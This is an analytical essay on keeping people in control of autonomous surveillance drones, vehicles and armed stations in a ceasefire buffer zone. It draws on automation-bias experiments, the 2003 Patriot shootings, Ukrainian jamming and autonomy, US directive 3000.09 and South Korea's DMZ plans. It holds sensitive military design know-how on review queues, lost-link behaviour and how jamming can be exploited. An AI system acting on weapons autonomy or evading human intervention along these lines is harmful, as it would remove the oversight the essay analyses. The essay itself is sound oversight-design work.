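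People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after receiving its advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they know. Participants also changed their answers more often when the picture was harder to read. If reviewers behave the same way, they will depend on the software most in fog, when it is least reliable.

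Changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so these percentages are not error rates. The fall at the upper end also depends on a small group, the 25 participants who answered both questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked at the rounds in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

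| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which they switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only trials with wrong advice, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials in which they did not take up right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were clearly less prone to automation bias. They also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, switching in 8.5% of cases when it had been through extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be the reason, but their design cannot prove it. The two surveys were three years apart, during which AI changed rapidly, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The cadets, who looked at aircraft silhouettes for ten seconds, were also working in quite different conditions from a reviewer six hours into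 a night shift.

The third row probably exaggerates how widespread distrust of the AI was. The paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the 516 cadet trials are nearly as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, which should total about 524. If the count includes rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer, many of these cadets had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues also caution that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their own answers.

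Distrust can still do great harm. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people trusted a normally reliable system less once they had seen it fail. Reviewers in the buffer zone see their system fail every day, since only 9% of its alerts are real. A reviewer who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 91% of the time but would never find an intruder.

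Better software would reduce this distrust but could worsen automation bias. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if a person approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it.

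The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* describes the first case. A Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at night when a Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew believed they were under attack and followed their rules for self-defence, according to a minister's statement in Hansard (2004). The minister listed several contributing causes, including the failure of the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly and the broad criteria by which the Patriot classified missiles. FlightGlobal (2004) also lists firing doctrine and training as contributing causes.

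Commanders then tried to give people a second look at targets before the system fired. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Later, interference between radars produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten. The first available launcher fired and destroyed an American F-18.

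US Patriot units engaged 11 targets in that phase of the war, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. They successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles, and the other two targets were these aircraft. A crew that had seen only the successes would have had good reason to trust the system.

Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He writes that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in a much more cluttered sky, and the early guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode. The army became confident in it after the 1991 Gulf War. In his view the army trusted the system naively, did not prepare crews to oversee it, and did not accept that supervising a machine is a different job from operating one.

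Hawley had warned against the automatic mode in 1992, so he may be inclined to see the shootings as proof that he was right, but his argument fits the second shooting well. The person supervising the system had full authority and gave the order that led to the shot, but he did not understand what his order would do. An army board recommended formally reprimanding him for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley considers that unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

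The F-18 case shows why unlocking an armed station in the buffer zone must never by itself make it fire, and why the duty officer's screen has to show what each station will do next.

### Ukraine and review in name only

A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US security publication, argued that human approval can remain as a procedure after it has stopped being meaningful. There may be too many targets to review, or engagements may move too fast for a person to follow.

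The article's main evidence is Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and allocate the weapons, and Ukrainian officials say the software filters information for human judgement and does not replace that judgement. The article also describes Octopus, an interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each target.

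These facts show that the volume is high and that Ukraine has dropped individual approval for some defensive weapons. The article's claim that exhausted analysts "rubber-stamp" Avengers' recommendations is an opinion. The article does not include the number of analysts, the time they spend on each target, how often they disagree with the software, or how often they are wrong.

The volume alone does not make review impossible. At 4 minutes each, 12,000 reviews take 800 hours, which about 29 analysts could complete in a week if each worked 42 hours and spent two-thirds of that time on reviews. Ukraine may not have 29 people to spare, since the article reports frontline units at 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and a quick look at a picture may not be enough to validate a target. Whether these reviews are real depends on staffing and time, both of which could be measured.

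The article also states that rubber-stamping has already occurred in Gaza, but this is disputed. Early reports described Israeli operators who had only seconds to decide on targets generated by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think this is probably wrong and attribute the results to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. If they are right, an attentive reviewer would not have solved the problem, because the commanders had set the required confidence too low.

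The article recommends keeping a human in the loop for slow, high-stakes decisions and using supervised autonomy against mass drone attacks. Most decisions in the buffer zone are slow, so a commander there has less excuse than a Ukrainian commander for reviews that are only a formality.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

A workload cap has the strongest support. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three reviewers would reach 70% at about 31 alerts an hour. Those studies did not involve a ceasefire line, but the queue calculation suggests a similar limit for a different reason.

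The order also has to state what happens above the cap. A fourth reviewer on call would cut the average wait at 40 alerts an hour from 9.6 minutes to 1.1. Filling that post around the clock would take four more people, so it makes sense to call someone in for the busy hours. The centre can also sort the queue. If the most urgent tenth of alerts go first, they wait about 1.2 minutes, while the rest wait 10.5. Sorting needs no extra reviewers, but if software does it, an intruder it scores low goes to the back of the queue. While the centre is over its cap, drones should also need consent for flights that normally go ahead unless a reviewer objects, because no reviewer is free to object.

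In an independent second review, another person judges the same alert without knowing the first person's answer. The evidence for it is indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best designs against automation bias make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently, but that finding concerns how one person works. If two cadets each accepted wrong advice 8.3% of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would accept it in only 0.7% of cases. A second person may help less than this, because a blurred picture that misleads one cadet will often mislead the other.

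The centre also does not have time to review every alert twice, because 30 alerts an hour would need 60 reviews and it can do 45. If it double-checks only three alerts an hour, the average wait rises from 1.8 minutes to 2.7, which is tolerable. The three should be alerts that might lead to the use of force or send a machine towards people.

Seeded test alerts are invented or recorded cases that a supervisor mixes in with the real ones. They would give a reviewer who meets an intruder every four months regular practice, and would show how often he misses one. The case for them rests more on this reasoning than on trials with military reviewers. One test an hour for each reviewer adds three alerts, which affects the queue as much as the three second reviews do. Judging a reviewer fairly takes many tests, because one who catches 16 out of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 56% to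 94%. A reviewer could also mistake a real intruder for a test, so he should treat every alert as real until he has recorded his answer. The software must block any order to a machine that results from a test.

Rotating reviewers to other work before they tire could plausibly reduce boredom, but there is little evidence for any particular interval on a ceasefire line. Cummings and Mitchell note that people need time to reorient when they turn to a new problem, though they could not measure how much. If handovers took five minutes of every hour, the average wait at 30 alerts an hour would rise from 1.8 to about 2.8 minutes. At 40 alerts an hour, it would rise to about 45 minutes. The centre should therefore rotate people often on quiet nights, when boredom is the danger and there is time to spare, and postpone handovers during busy periods.

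The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to explain why the software raised an alert. Kahn and colleagues report research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. In the drone experiment, one version of the software highlighted future busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users, again only three people, became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

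The raw picture in each alert lets a reviewer judge for himself, but he should record his view before he sees the software's label. Participants in both aircraft experiments answered first, and some still switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Reviewers who see the label first may well be more easily swayed by it. Teaching them about AI could help, but a short course might only bring a beginner to the middle of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, where people are overconfident. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards for users' understanding of a system, and warns that the interface can contribute to bias even in highly trained pilots.

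Authority to refuse means a reviewer may reject a recommendation, or answer "I can't tell", without having to prove the software wrong. The support for this comes mainly from cases like Patriot, where Hawley found that the command climate had reinforced the crews' trust in the system. Kahn and colleagues add that when staff follow standing procedures that place more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not with the reviewer's bias. A written right to refuse will not help much if the duty officer praises whoever clears the queue fastest. Refusing is not always safe either, as the *Vincennes* crew showed, so reviewers should give a short reason whether they accept or reject. The duty officer should judge them by their answers to the test alerts, where the truth is known, not by how many alerts they clear.

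## How people intervene, and what happens when the link is lost

A reviewer's refusal works only if it reaches the machine while the machine can still act on it. Suppose he rejects a plan to send a drone over an orchard near the northern army's line. He can call the drone back if it took off ten seconds ago, but if soldiers have already filmed it above their trenches, he can only help explain the flight.

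### Six ways to intervene

People in the command centre can intervene in six ways, and each depends on something the designer has to build into the machine.

| Intervention | What the machine must be able to do | When it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Wait safely, show exactly what it proposes, and check that the scene still matches when the answer arrives | The scene has changed and the approval no longer fits it |
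| Veto | Announce the action, count down and confirm that it has received the refusal | The countdown ends before anyone has understood the announcement |
| Hold | Pause in a stable condition, such as hovering, parked or locked | The machine is already somewhere it must not stay, such as a road junction |
| Redirect | Accept a new task halfway through an old one and check it against the limits | It has too little battery or too little room to turn |
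| Recall | Follow a permitted route home and keep enough energy for it | The trip home needs more energy than the battery holds |
| Shut down | Cut the motors or the firing circuit without relying on the faulty software | The shot has been fired, or the aircraft would fall on someone |

The deadline for an intervention can change during a flight. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second needs about 13 minutes to return from 12 km away in still air, but 20 minutes against a headwind of 5 metres per second. If it has 15 minutes of battery left, the duty officer can recall it in still air but not against that headwind, so the screen should show how long a recall remains possible.

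Shutting down, the intervention most people think of first, is often the worst choice for an aircraft but suits a ground vehicle or a gun much better. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons adopts the principle that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Its definition of an operator-supervised weapon also sets a deadline, since operators must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

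The directive is now less strict about where the person who can shut down a weapon must be. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 version, compares it with the new text. The 2012 version exempted a supervised defensive weapon from senior review only if people were at the same site, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new version also exempts networked weapons that defend a site from elsewhere. Shutting down such a weapon may depend on the same radio link as the other five interventions, so losing that link could prevent all six.

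The armed stations in the buffer zone need a way to shut down without receiving a message. Each station can be designed to stay unlocked only while it keeps receiving a signal from the command centre, and to lock itself when the signal stops. The five-minute limit on unlocking still applies, but a station that loses the signal locks without waiting for the limit to expire.

### What silence means

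If the machine needs the reviewer's consent, it does not act when he is silent, but if he has only a veto, it goes ahead. The machine cannot detect the reason for his silence. He may be busy with another alert, his screen may have frozen, or he may be staring at the picture and unable to decide. The designer therefore has to ask whether action or inaction would do more harm when nobody has decided.

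An undecided reviewer is the easiest to help. A third button on the screen can stop the countdown without rejecting the action, which gives the reviewer time to look at another camera. If the reviewer then forgets about the action, it should stay blocked.

Requiring a person to approve every interception during a mass drone attack may cause more military and civilian casualties than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second, according to The Cipher Brief's opinion article. The article has no casualty figures to support this, but the reasoning is sound when many drones arrive at once, the targets are clearly machines and people will die if the defence waits.

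American policy partly follows this reasoning, because its exemption for defending staffed sites and crewed platforms covers only sudden or massed attacks. Scharre points out that the exemption for defending unmanned vehicles lacks that condition. An operator's silence may therefore count as approval to defend an unmanned vehicle, even when there is time to ask.

The new American targeting doctrine is less clear about what a machine does if the person monitoring it does not respond, which a designer would need to know. It describes future systems in which AI initiates actions "with human monitoring". This could mean that a person must approve each action or merely watches. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in the report carried by NDTV, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That statement describes present systems, so it neither contradicts the doctrine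 nor clarifies it.

### Ten minutes for a man on foot

The time budget is the time between detection and the last moment when an action can still make a difference, divided among the steps of the loop. Suppose a camera detects a man 900 metres from one army's line, walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, so that he will reach it in 600 seconds. The force wants to warn him before then, and the reviewer must refer the decision to the duty officer because soldiers may also hear the warning.

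The table uses the average queues at 30 and 40 alerts an hour. All times are in seconds.

| Step | 30 alerts an hour | 40 alerts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 10 | 10 |
| Link to the command centre | 2 | 2 |
| Queue | 107 | 574 |
| Review | 240 | 240 |
| Referral to the duty officer | 90 | 90 |
| Return link and action | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 459 | 926 |
| Time available | 600 | 600 |

At 30 alerts an hour, the loop finishes with 141 seconds to spare, when the man is still about 210 m from the line. At 40, the warning comes 326 seconds late, by which time he could be nearly 500 m beyond the line. The cameras, radio and reviewers work at the same speed in both columns, so buying a faster radio would not help.

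Even in the first column, some alerts are handled too late, because both the queue and the review vary in length. The four other steps take 112 seconds, which leaves 488 for waiting and reviewing. Under the same assumptions as the queue calculation, those two steps take longer than that for about one alert in four, and the loop fails those walkers. A designer who compares only the average with the time available will miss these failures and approve the loop. At 40 alerts an hour, 58% are too late.

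The easiest fix is to move alerts about people walking towards a line to the front of the queue. At 40 alerts an hour, the most urgent tenth wait only about 70 seconds, which reduces the total to about 420 seconds. The duty officer can also look at an alert while the reviewer is still working on it. This saves up to 90 seconds, but when only 9% of alerts are real, about ten false alerts interrupt him for each real one.

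No such repair gives the national headquarters enough time to answer. If headquarters takes two hours, the force would have to detect the man almost 11 km away, so headquarters has to decide such cases in advance.

### Forty-five seconds for a drone

A drone that flies at 20 metres per second covers the same 900 m in 45 seconds. Sensing, transmission over the two links and the action take 22 of those seconds, which leaves a person 23 seconds for a review that normally takes ten times as long.

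People may not have time to use a veto. If the 23-second countdown joins the ordinary queue at 30 alerts an hour, there is a 40% chance that nobody will open it before it runs out. At 40 alerts an hour, the chance is 77%. A reviewer who opens it after 15 seconds has 8 seconds left to work out whose drone it is, what the software intends to do about it and whether that would be a mistake. People in the aircraft experiments had about as long to make a much simpler judgement.

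| Response | To the walker | To the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a fixed camera | Machine alone | Machine alone |
| Give a warning | Consent | Veto, with a person assigned to watch for it |
| Send an unarmed machine closer | Consent | None, since it would arrive too late |
| Use force | Consent | Consent, which will usually mean no shot |

A response can wait for a person's consent if even the slow cases fit within the time available. If they do not, letting the force proceed unless a person vetoes the step is defensible only when the force can undo the step or apologise for it, as with a recorded radio warning to the drone's operator. The veto is nominal unless someone has a picture and one button in front of them and no task other than watching the countdown.

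A nominal veto does little harm for the recorded minefield message, because a mistaken warning is less dangerous than a long countdown. A man walking toward the mines from 100 m away will reach them in 67 seconds.

In the last row, the force waits for consent before acting against a drone. Its job in the buffer zone is to watch a ceasefire, and a drone flying towards one army's line may belong to that army and be on its way home. That army also has its own defences. Waiting will still worry readers used to air defence, because if the drone is armed and about to strike, the force will usually lose whatever it hits. If the drone threatens people the force has to protect, such as the staff of the command centre, headquarters can approve a supervised weapon for that site alone.

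### Buying time

The time budget depends partly on design. Detecting the walker 150 m further out adds 100 seconds, and detecting him at 1,389 m would allow enough time for even the slow loop, which takes 926 seconds. For the drone, the same 150 m adds only 7.5 seconds, and giving people the full 459 seconds would require detecting it more than 9 km away.

Detecting people at longer range can leave operators less time to intervene. A man fills fewer pixels at that distance, so the classifier makes more mistakes. If the extra range raises alerts from 30 to 40 an hour, each alert waits an average of 467 seconds longer, during which the man walks 700 m. The new camera would have to see at least 700 m further to restore the old margin.

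A barrier adds time only if it stands between the place where the force detects people and the line they are approaching. A ditch that takes five minutes to cross adds 300 seconds if it is there, but nothing if people cross it before a camera sees them. Barriers also obstruct farmers and ambulances, the ceasefire agreement may forbid them, and drones can fly over them.

Warnings can save time by producing evidence. A lost farmer who hears a loudspeaker may stop, wave or turn back, and the reviewer then needs less time to judge what he is doing. But a frightened man may run, which does not show that he is hostile. If he doubles his walking pace, he covers the remaining 450 m in 150 seconds instead of 300.

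Other reversible steps can begin during the review. A second fixed camera can turn towards the man, and a vehicle can start its motor without moving. The designer has to stop such steps from amounting to a decision. If a drone is already overhead and a vehicle is beside the track, a tired duty officer may feel that someone has begun an interception and that he ought to finish it. Each step therefore needs a defined way to reverse it, and the machine should do so unless a person approves the next step.

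### How a machine detects a lost link

All these interventions need a working link. A link is lost when an autonomous element can no longer communicate with its command centre. Causes include a hill, a flat battery, heavy rain, a failed relay mast, two transmitters on one frequency and deliberate jamming. If the command centre itself loses power, every machine loses its link at once.

A machine can detect only that expected messages have stopped. The two ends usually exchange a short signal, often called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals and treat the link as lost after a set number of signals are missed.

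The number of missing signals that counts as a lost link is a compromise between false alarms and the distance a drone flies uncorrected. Suppose a drone expects one signal a second and a poor link drops 10% of them at random. If three missing signals in a row count as a lost link, the drone will raise about 78 false alarms a day. With five it will raise fewer than one a day, and with ten practically none. But at 15 metres per second the drone flies 45 m in three seconds, 75 m in five and 150 m in ten, and nobody can correct it during that time. Real signals also vanish in clusters. For example, a drone behind a barn may lose twenty in a row.

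Two timeouts work better than one. After five seconds without a signal, the drone can stop and hover, and after a minute it can begin its full lost-link procedure. Most false alarms then delay the drone by only a few seconds.

A link can also fail in only one direction. The drone may still receive orders while the command centre no longer receives its pictures, so the reviewers think they have lost it and the drone's software registers no fault. Each heartbeat should therefore require a reply. When the link returns, orders that were waiting in the network may arrive all at once, including a 20-minute-old instruction to block a track. The machine should discard these old orders, report where it is and wait for a person to tell it what to do next.

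### How each safe state can cause an incident

A safe state is what an element does when it may not continue. The name is misleading, because no state is safe everywhere.

| Safe state | Where it works | How it can cause an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | A short break in the link, with a reliable position and light wind | A drone drifts over the line, or hovers above a village until its battery fails |
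| Return | A clear route home that stays away from people and both armies | A drone takes the straight route and cuts across a bend in the line |
| Continue | A fixed patrol that only records | A vehicle drives on into a crowd that gathered after the link failed |
| Stop | A ground vehicle or a gun | A vehicle blocks the only road to a clinic, or a drone lands among mines or on the wrong side |

The drifting drone is a serious case because one jammer may block both the radio link and the satellite signals that tell the drone where it is. The drone then cannot use satellite positioning to hold still, and its software can no longer apply the 300 m limit. In a wind of 5 metres per second, it can drift across the whole 300 m strip in one minute. To the soldiers opposite, its slow, steady crossing would look deliberate. A camera that compares successive views of the ground can reduce the drift,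 but it works badly over snow or in the dark.

The zone's limits allow no more than four vehicles to move at once, so vehicles that return home when they lose their link can break the limits if many lose it together. If a relay mast fails and ten vehicles start for home, the other army will see all ten moving just when the command centre can no longer explain each one's movement. The vehicles should instead stop, or leave one after another at times fixed in advance.

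If the drones return home when jammed, anyone who learns this can switch on a jammer to clear the area and cross unseen. Fixed cameras with cables and their own storage make this tactic less useful because they keep recording.

The right response to a lost link depends on the machine, its location and what else has failed. In the buffer zone, a drone could hover for a minute and then fly home along a route that stays 300 m from both lines. If it had also lost its position fix, it would land at once on the nearest ground its camera shows is clear, because a drone in a field is easier to explain than one over a trench. A vehicle would pull off the track, stop and switch on a light so that nobody runs into it. Cameras would keep recording, and armed stations would lock.

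While the link is down, the machine should not begin any action that normally goes ahead unless a person vetoes it, because a veto cannot reach the machine. The minefield message can be an exception, within its limit of three an hour, because the minefield is just as dangerous to someone on foot when the link is down.

People in the command centre can still manage the situation if they know what a machine will do after it loses its link. The duty officer cannot stop the drone, but if it follows a fixed procedure, he can work out that it should be over the river in four minutes and keep everything else away. This would be harder if the drone's software selected from many options, which is a reason to keep lost-link behaviour simple even where the software could do more.

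### The American rule for lost communications

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, the system "does not autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone could therefore still attack a tank its operator had chosen before jamming began, but it could not choose another one itself.

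The rule did not require the weapon to return, stop or abandon the first target, even if the tank had since parked beside a school. Senior officials could still approve a weapon that fell outside the rule.

The Department of Defense left that sentence out when it reissued the directive in 2023, but other provisions preserve much of its effect. A weapon that picked new targets after losing its link would no longer count as semi-autonomous. The exemption also now excludes any weapon with an autonomous mode, which Scharre reads as making clear that such a weapon must go through the review. A drone that normally waited for an operator but chose its own targets when jammed would have such a mode, so it would generally need senior approval.

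Scharre also notes that the 2012 text limited only when a weapon could engage targets, while the new one also limits where. The geographic limit matters most after a link has failed, because nobody can then recall a weapon that strays outside its intended area.

A designer for a sensitive environment should restore the old sentence and make it stricter. In the buffer zone, any target selection made before the link failed should lapse when the link is lost, because the reviewer approved it based on what he could see, and he can no longer see whether a child has walked into view.

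### What jamming changed in Ukraine

Ukraine shows why armed forces at war want the opposite. A pilot who steers a small attack drone by video needs a stable radio link until impact, and electronic warfare often breaks that link before then. Ukrainian companies responded with small computer modules that let the drone finish the flight by itself. The pilot picks a target on the screen, the software locks on to it, and the drone keeps flying toward it when the video cuts out.

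CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Units often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. CSIS describes the gain as three- to fourfold, which fits a starting rate of 20%, but from 10% it would be seven- or eightfold. The figures are rough because some interviewees sell these systems and a strike could count as a success within a "reasonable radius" of the target. An improvement is plausible, since a drone that does not need the radio is much harder to stop with a jammer.

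Target recognition has moved on board as well. According to CSIS, the range at which software could recognise a target grew from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in good conditions. Pilots can hand over control earlier when the drone can lock on from further away. In 2024 the Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5% of the nearly two million built in the country that year, and people still decided whether to engage.

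There is much less evidence of drones choosing their own targets than of drones finishing an attack on a target already chosen. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia. The drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal, and identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision. Just Security also describes the V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, but the description of it as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence.

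Jamming has clearly pushed drones towards doing more of the attack on their own, but how often they now pick the target is uncertain. Semafor mentions drones that choose their own targets when jammed, but only in one sentence and without naming a source. The Cipher Brief is more cautious, reporting that full autonomy remains rare and that most of the automation handles final guidance, navigation through jamming and collision avoidance.

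Some forces still use remote control. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 with dozens of ground vehicles and small drones, but no infantry, and people steered the machines remotely throughout. A year later, The Cipher Brief reports, remotely controlled armed ground robots held frontline positions for 45 straight days, with a reload every 48 hours. Ukrainian officials called it a first in modern warfare.

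If the account is accurate, people can keep armed machines under direct control for weeks in a heavily contested place. It would be stronger evidence if it recorded how often the links failed, what the robots did when they failed, and how hard the Russians tried to take the positions. A stationary robot can also use a cable or a carefully placed antenna, which a drone in flight usually cannot.

### Acting alone or doing nothing

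The argument for letting weapons act after link loss is that if a weapon stops whenever it is jammed, the enemy can defeat it with a cheap transmitter and will switch one on before every attack. The soldiers or civilians whom the weapon was protecting then lose that protection. The Department of Defense makes a related point in its definition of failure, which covers jamming and degraded communications. Under that definition, reducing the risk of failure does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

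The argument for inaction also rests on the threat of jamming. If a weapon begins to choose its own targets when the link fails, whoever controls the jammer decides when human control ends. They can jam the link while farmers are in the field, or send a decoy and film the result. A storm or a broken mast could also cut the link. Nobody could then correct the weapon's first mistake before it made another, and other weapons with the same software might be making the same mistake.

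Either rule therefore gives an opponent some power over the force. In open war, losing the weapon is often the greater danger, but on a ceasefire line the greater danger is usually a wrongful shot. Suppose an armed station covers one of the zone's eight 5 km stretches and loses its link for ten minutes a day. About nine of the zone's 10,000 daily tracked objects would pass through that stretch during the outage. If the station could fire at anything the classifier labelled an armed intruder, it would fire at something harmless about every 12 days and at a real intruder about every four months. The harmless objects would include deer and people carrying tools.

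Inaction does less harm there. In those ten minutes a day, the locked station would let through one armed intruder about every four months. The cameras would still record these intruders, many of whom would only be smugglers.

A station that loses its link should stay locked even when gunmen are attacking a village, because its classifier cannot distinguish them from villagers who have fetched their shotguns. This is the one case where the argument for autonomy keeps some force, since the station could otherwise stop the attack. A sensible attacker would try to break the link first, so a better answer than autonomy is to make its loss less likely. If two links are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down for an average of about nine seconds a day. A jammer could block two radios at once, but the stations do not move, so one link can be a buried cable. A plough or a saboteur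 can still cut the cable while the radio is jammed. The station then stays locked, and the village depends on soldiers or police close enough to reach it.

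## What must be agreed with the adversary and with allies

Several of the buffer zone's safeguards work only if people outside the force understand them. A drone that lands in a field after losing track of its position causes less alarm if the soldiers watching it know it is supposed to land. The duty officer can explain a strange journey only if somebody in the northern army answers the telephone and believes him. Allies present a similar difficulty, because one government's rules may keep an armed station locked while another government allows the station beside it to fire.

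### South Korea's plan for the Demilitarised Zone

South Korea is planning a force of this kind for the Demilitarized Zone, which has separated it from North Korea since the 1953 armistice. Michael Bosack, who wrote GCSP's brief on the subject, is a former deputy secretary of the commission that enforces the armistice for the UN Command, the American-led headquarters on the southern side. He describes a three-phase plan.

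In the first phase, machines join the soldiers already in the zone. The machines include drones, four-legged robots, six-wheeled vehicles and remotely controlled weapon stations. The army has already installed remotely controlled grenade launchers and heavy machine guns, and it is considering armed drones. In the second phase, fewer people stay in the zone, and operators control the machines from a hub in the rear. In the third, the machines work autonomously and people step in only to deal with incidents or problems. The plan as Bosack describes it does not exempt the armed machines from this last phase.

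The armistice has no provisions on unmanned systems. The two Koreas discussed drones near the border only once, in 2018, when they agreed to ban them within 10 km of the dividing line in the west and 15 km in the east. Both have since abandoned that agreement. Each side can therefore choose the reading of the armistice that suits it. A robot dog may patrol the zone if the armistice allows everything it does not forbid, but the patrol is a violation if the armistice allows only what it provides for.

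Drones have also caused disputes between the two states. North Korea flew them into the South in 2014, 2017 and 2022, and the South responded to the 2022 flights by sending its own drones north. The UN Command concluded that both sides had violated the armistice. In October 2024 the South Korean government sent drones to drop leaflets on Pyongyang, and in January 2026 the North accused it of at least two more flights. A North Korean officer who sees a surveillance drone over the zone therefore has reason to suspect it, whatever its design.

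Much of what happens in the zone is also hard to interpret. North Korean soldiers sometimes walk south to defect, and the system has to recognise a man who wants to surrender. Others do manual work there, and on a thermal camera their axes and other tools can look like small arms.

The weapon stations have failed once in an actual incident, when South Korean soldiers tried to fire one during an exchange of fire in May 2020. Bosack is more worried about the opposite fault, a gun that keeps firing after the operator releases the trigger. It stops only when the ammunition runs out or someone interrupts the supply. Under the second phase of the plan, there may be nobody close enough to do that.

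### Bosack's dilemmas and recommendations

Bosack identifies five dilemmas that a government must resolve before it puts such machines in a demilitarised zone. His five recommendations match them fairly closely.

| Dilemma | How it arises | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | The agreement does not mention the machines, so the other side may call them a violation | Write into the agreement which systems each side may use, for what, where and under whose oversight |
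| Moral | Software may misread who people are or what they intend, and a machine may use force | Keep a human in the loop for anything that can use force |
| Technological | Combat systems do not suit peace monitoring, and no commercial system is designed for such terrain | Buy or adapt systems for persistence, reliability, restraint and transparency |
| Practical | Machines stray, jam, break down and need software fixes | Pay for training and maintenance before deployment, and balance automation with human judgement |
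| Security | Each side assumes the worst about the other's machines and brings in more of its own | Tell the other side what the machines are for and use them predictably |

Bosack's second recommendation is stricter than the buffer zone's rules. He accepts autonomous operation for fixed surveillance equipment but wants all mobile or armed systems under direct human control, whereas the buffer zone's drones and vehicles choose their own routes. If four vehicles and four drones were moving at any given time, direct control would take eight operators on every shift. With four people to a post, that would add 32 staff to the 12 reviewers.

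The reason for his rule suggests a compromise that would need fewer operators. An unarmed vehicle that takes a wrong turn in the middle of the zone seldom worries either army, but the same mistake 200 m from a trench may draw fire. The force could therefore let machines steer themselves in the middle and have an operator steer any that the duty officer sends into the 300 m strips. Such trips are rare enough for one operator to handle.

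The brief offers an experienced practitioner's judgement, based mainly on one border, rather than the results of an equipment trial. Its account of how the other side may react is still more useful than a manufacturer's test would be, because Bosack has dealt with that side in person.

### The South Korean case for the machines

South Korean officials defend the change mostly by citing manpower and safety. In April 2026 the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, announced that the number of troops at frontline guard posts would fall from about 22,000 to 6,000, with artificial intelligence taking over much of the surveillance (Yun, *South Korea plans major cut to frontline troops*, 2026). Critics doubted that technology could make up for the missing soldiers while North Korean troops were crossing the line more often. Ahn replied that 6,000 was a target for about 2040, after staged reviews, and that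 the shrinking population made more efficient surveillance necessary (ABC Color, *Seúl aclara que la reducción de tropas en frontera intercoreana será "gradual"*, 2026).

An earlier pilot project suggests that watching the border may take few people. *Les forces armées sud-coréennes introduisent un système de surveillance d'IA à la frontière*, an early 2024 report by the South Korean broadcaster KBS World, says that three people in an "AI border centre" each watched 3 km of the border, and software made the first identifications. At that spacing, the full 240 km would take 80 watchers at a time, or 320 in total with four people taking turns at each post. Most of the 6,000 would therefore do other work, such as going to look at what the cameras had found. Each reviewer in the invented buffer zone covers more than 13 km, over four times as much as a watcher in the pilot.

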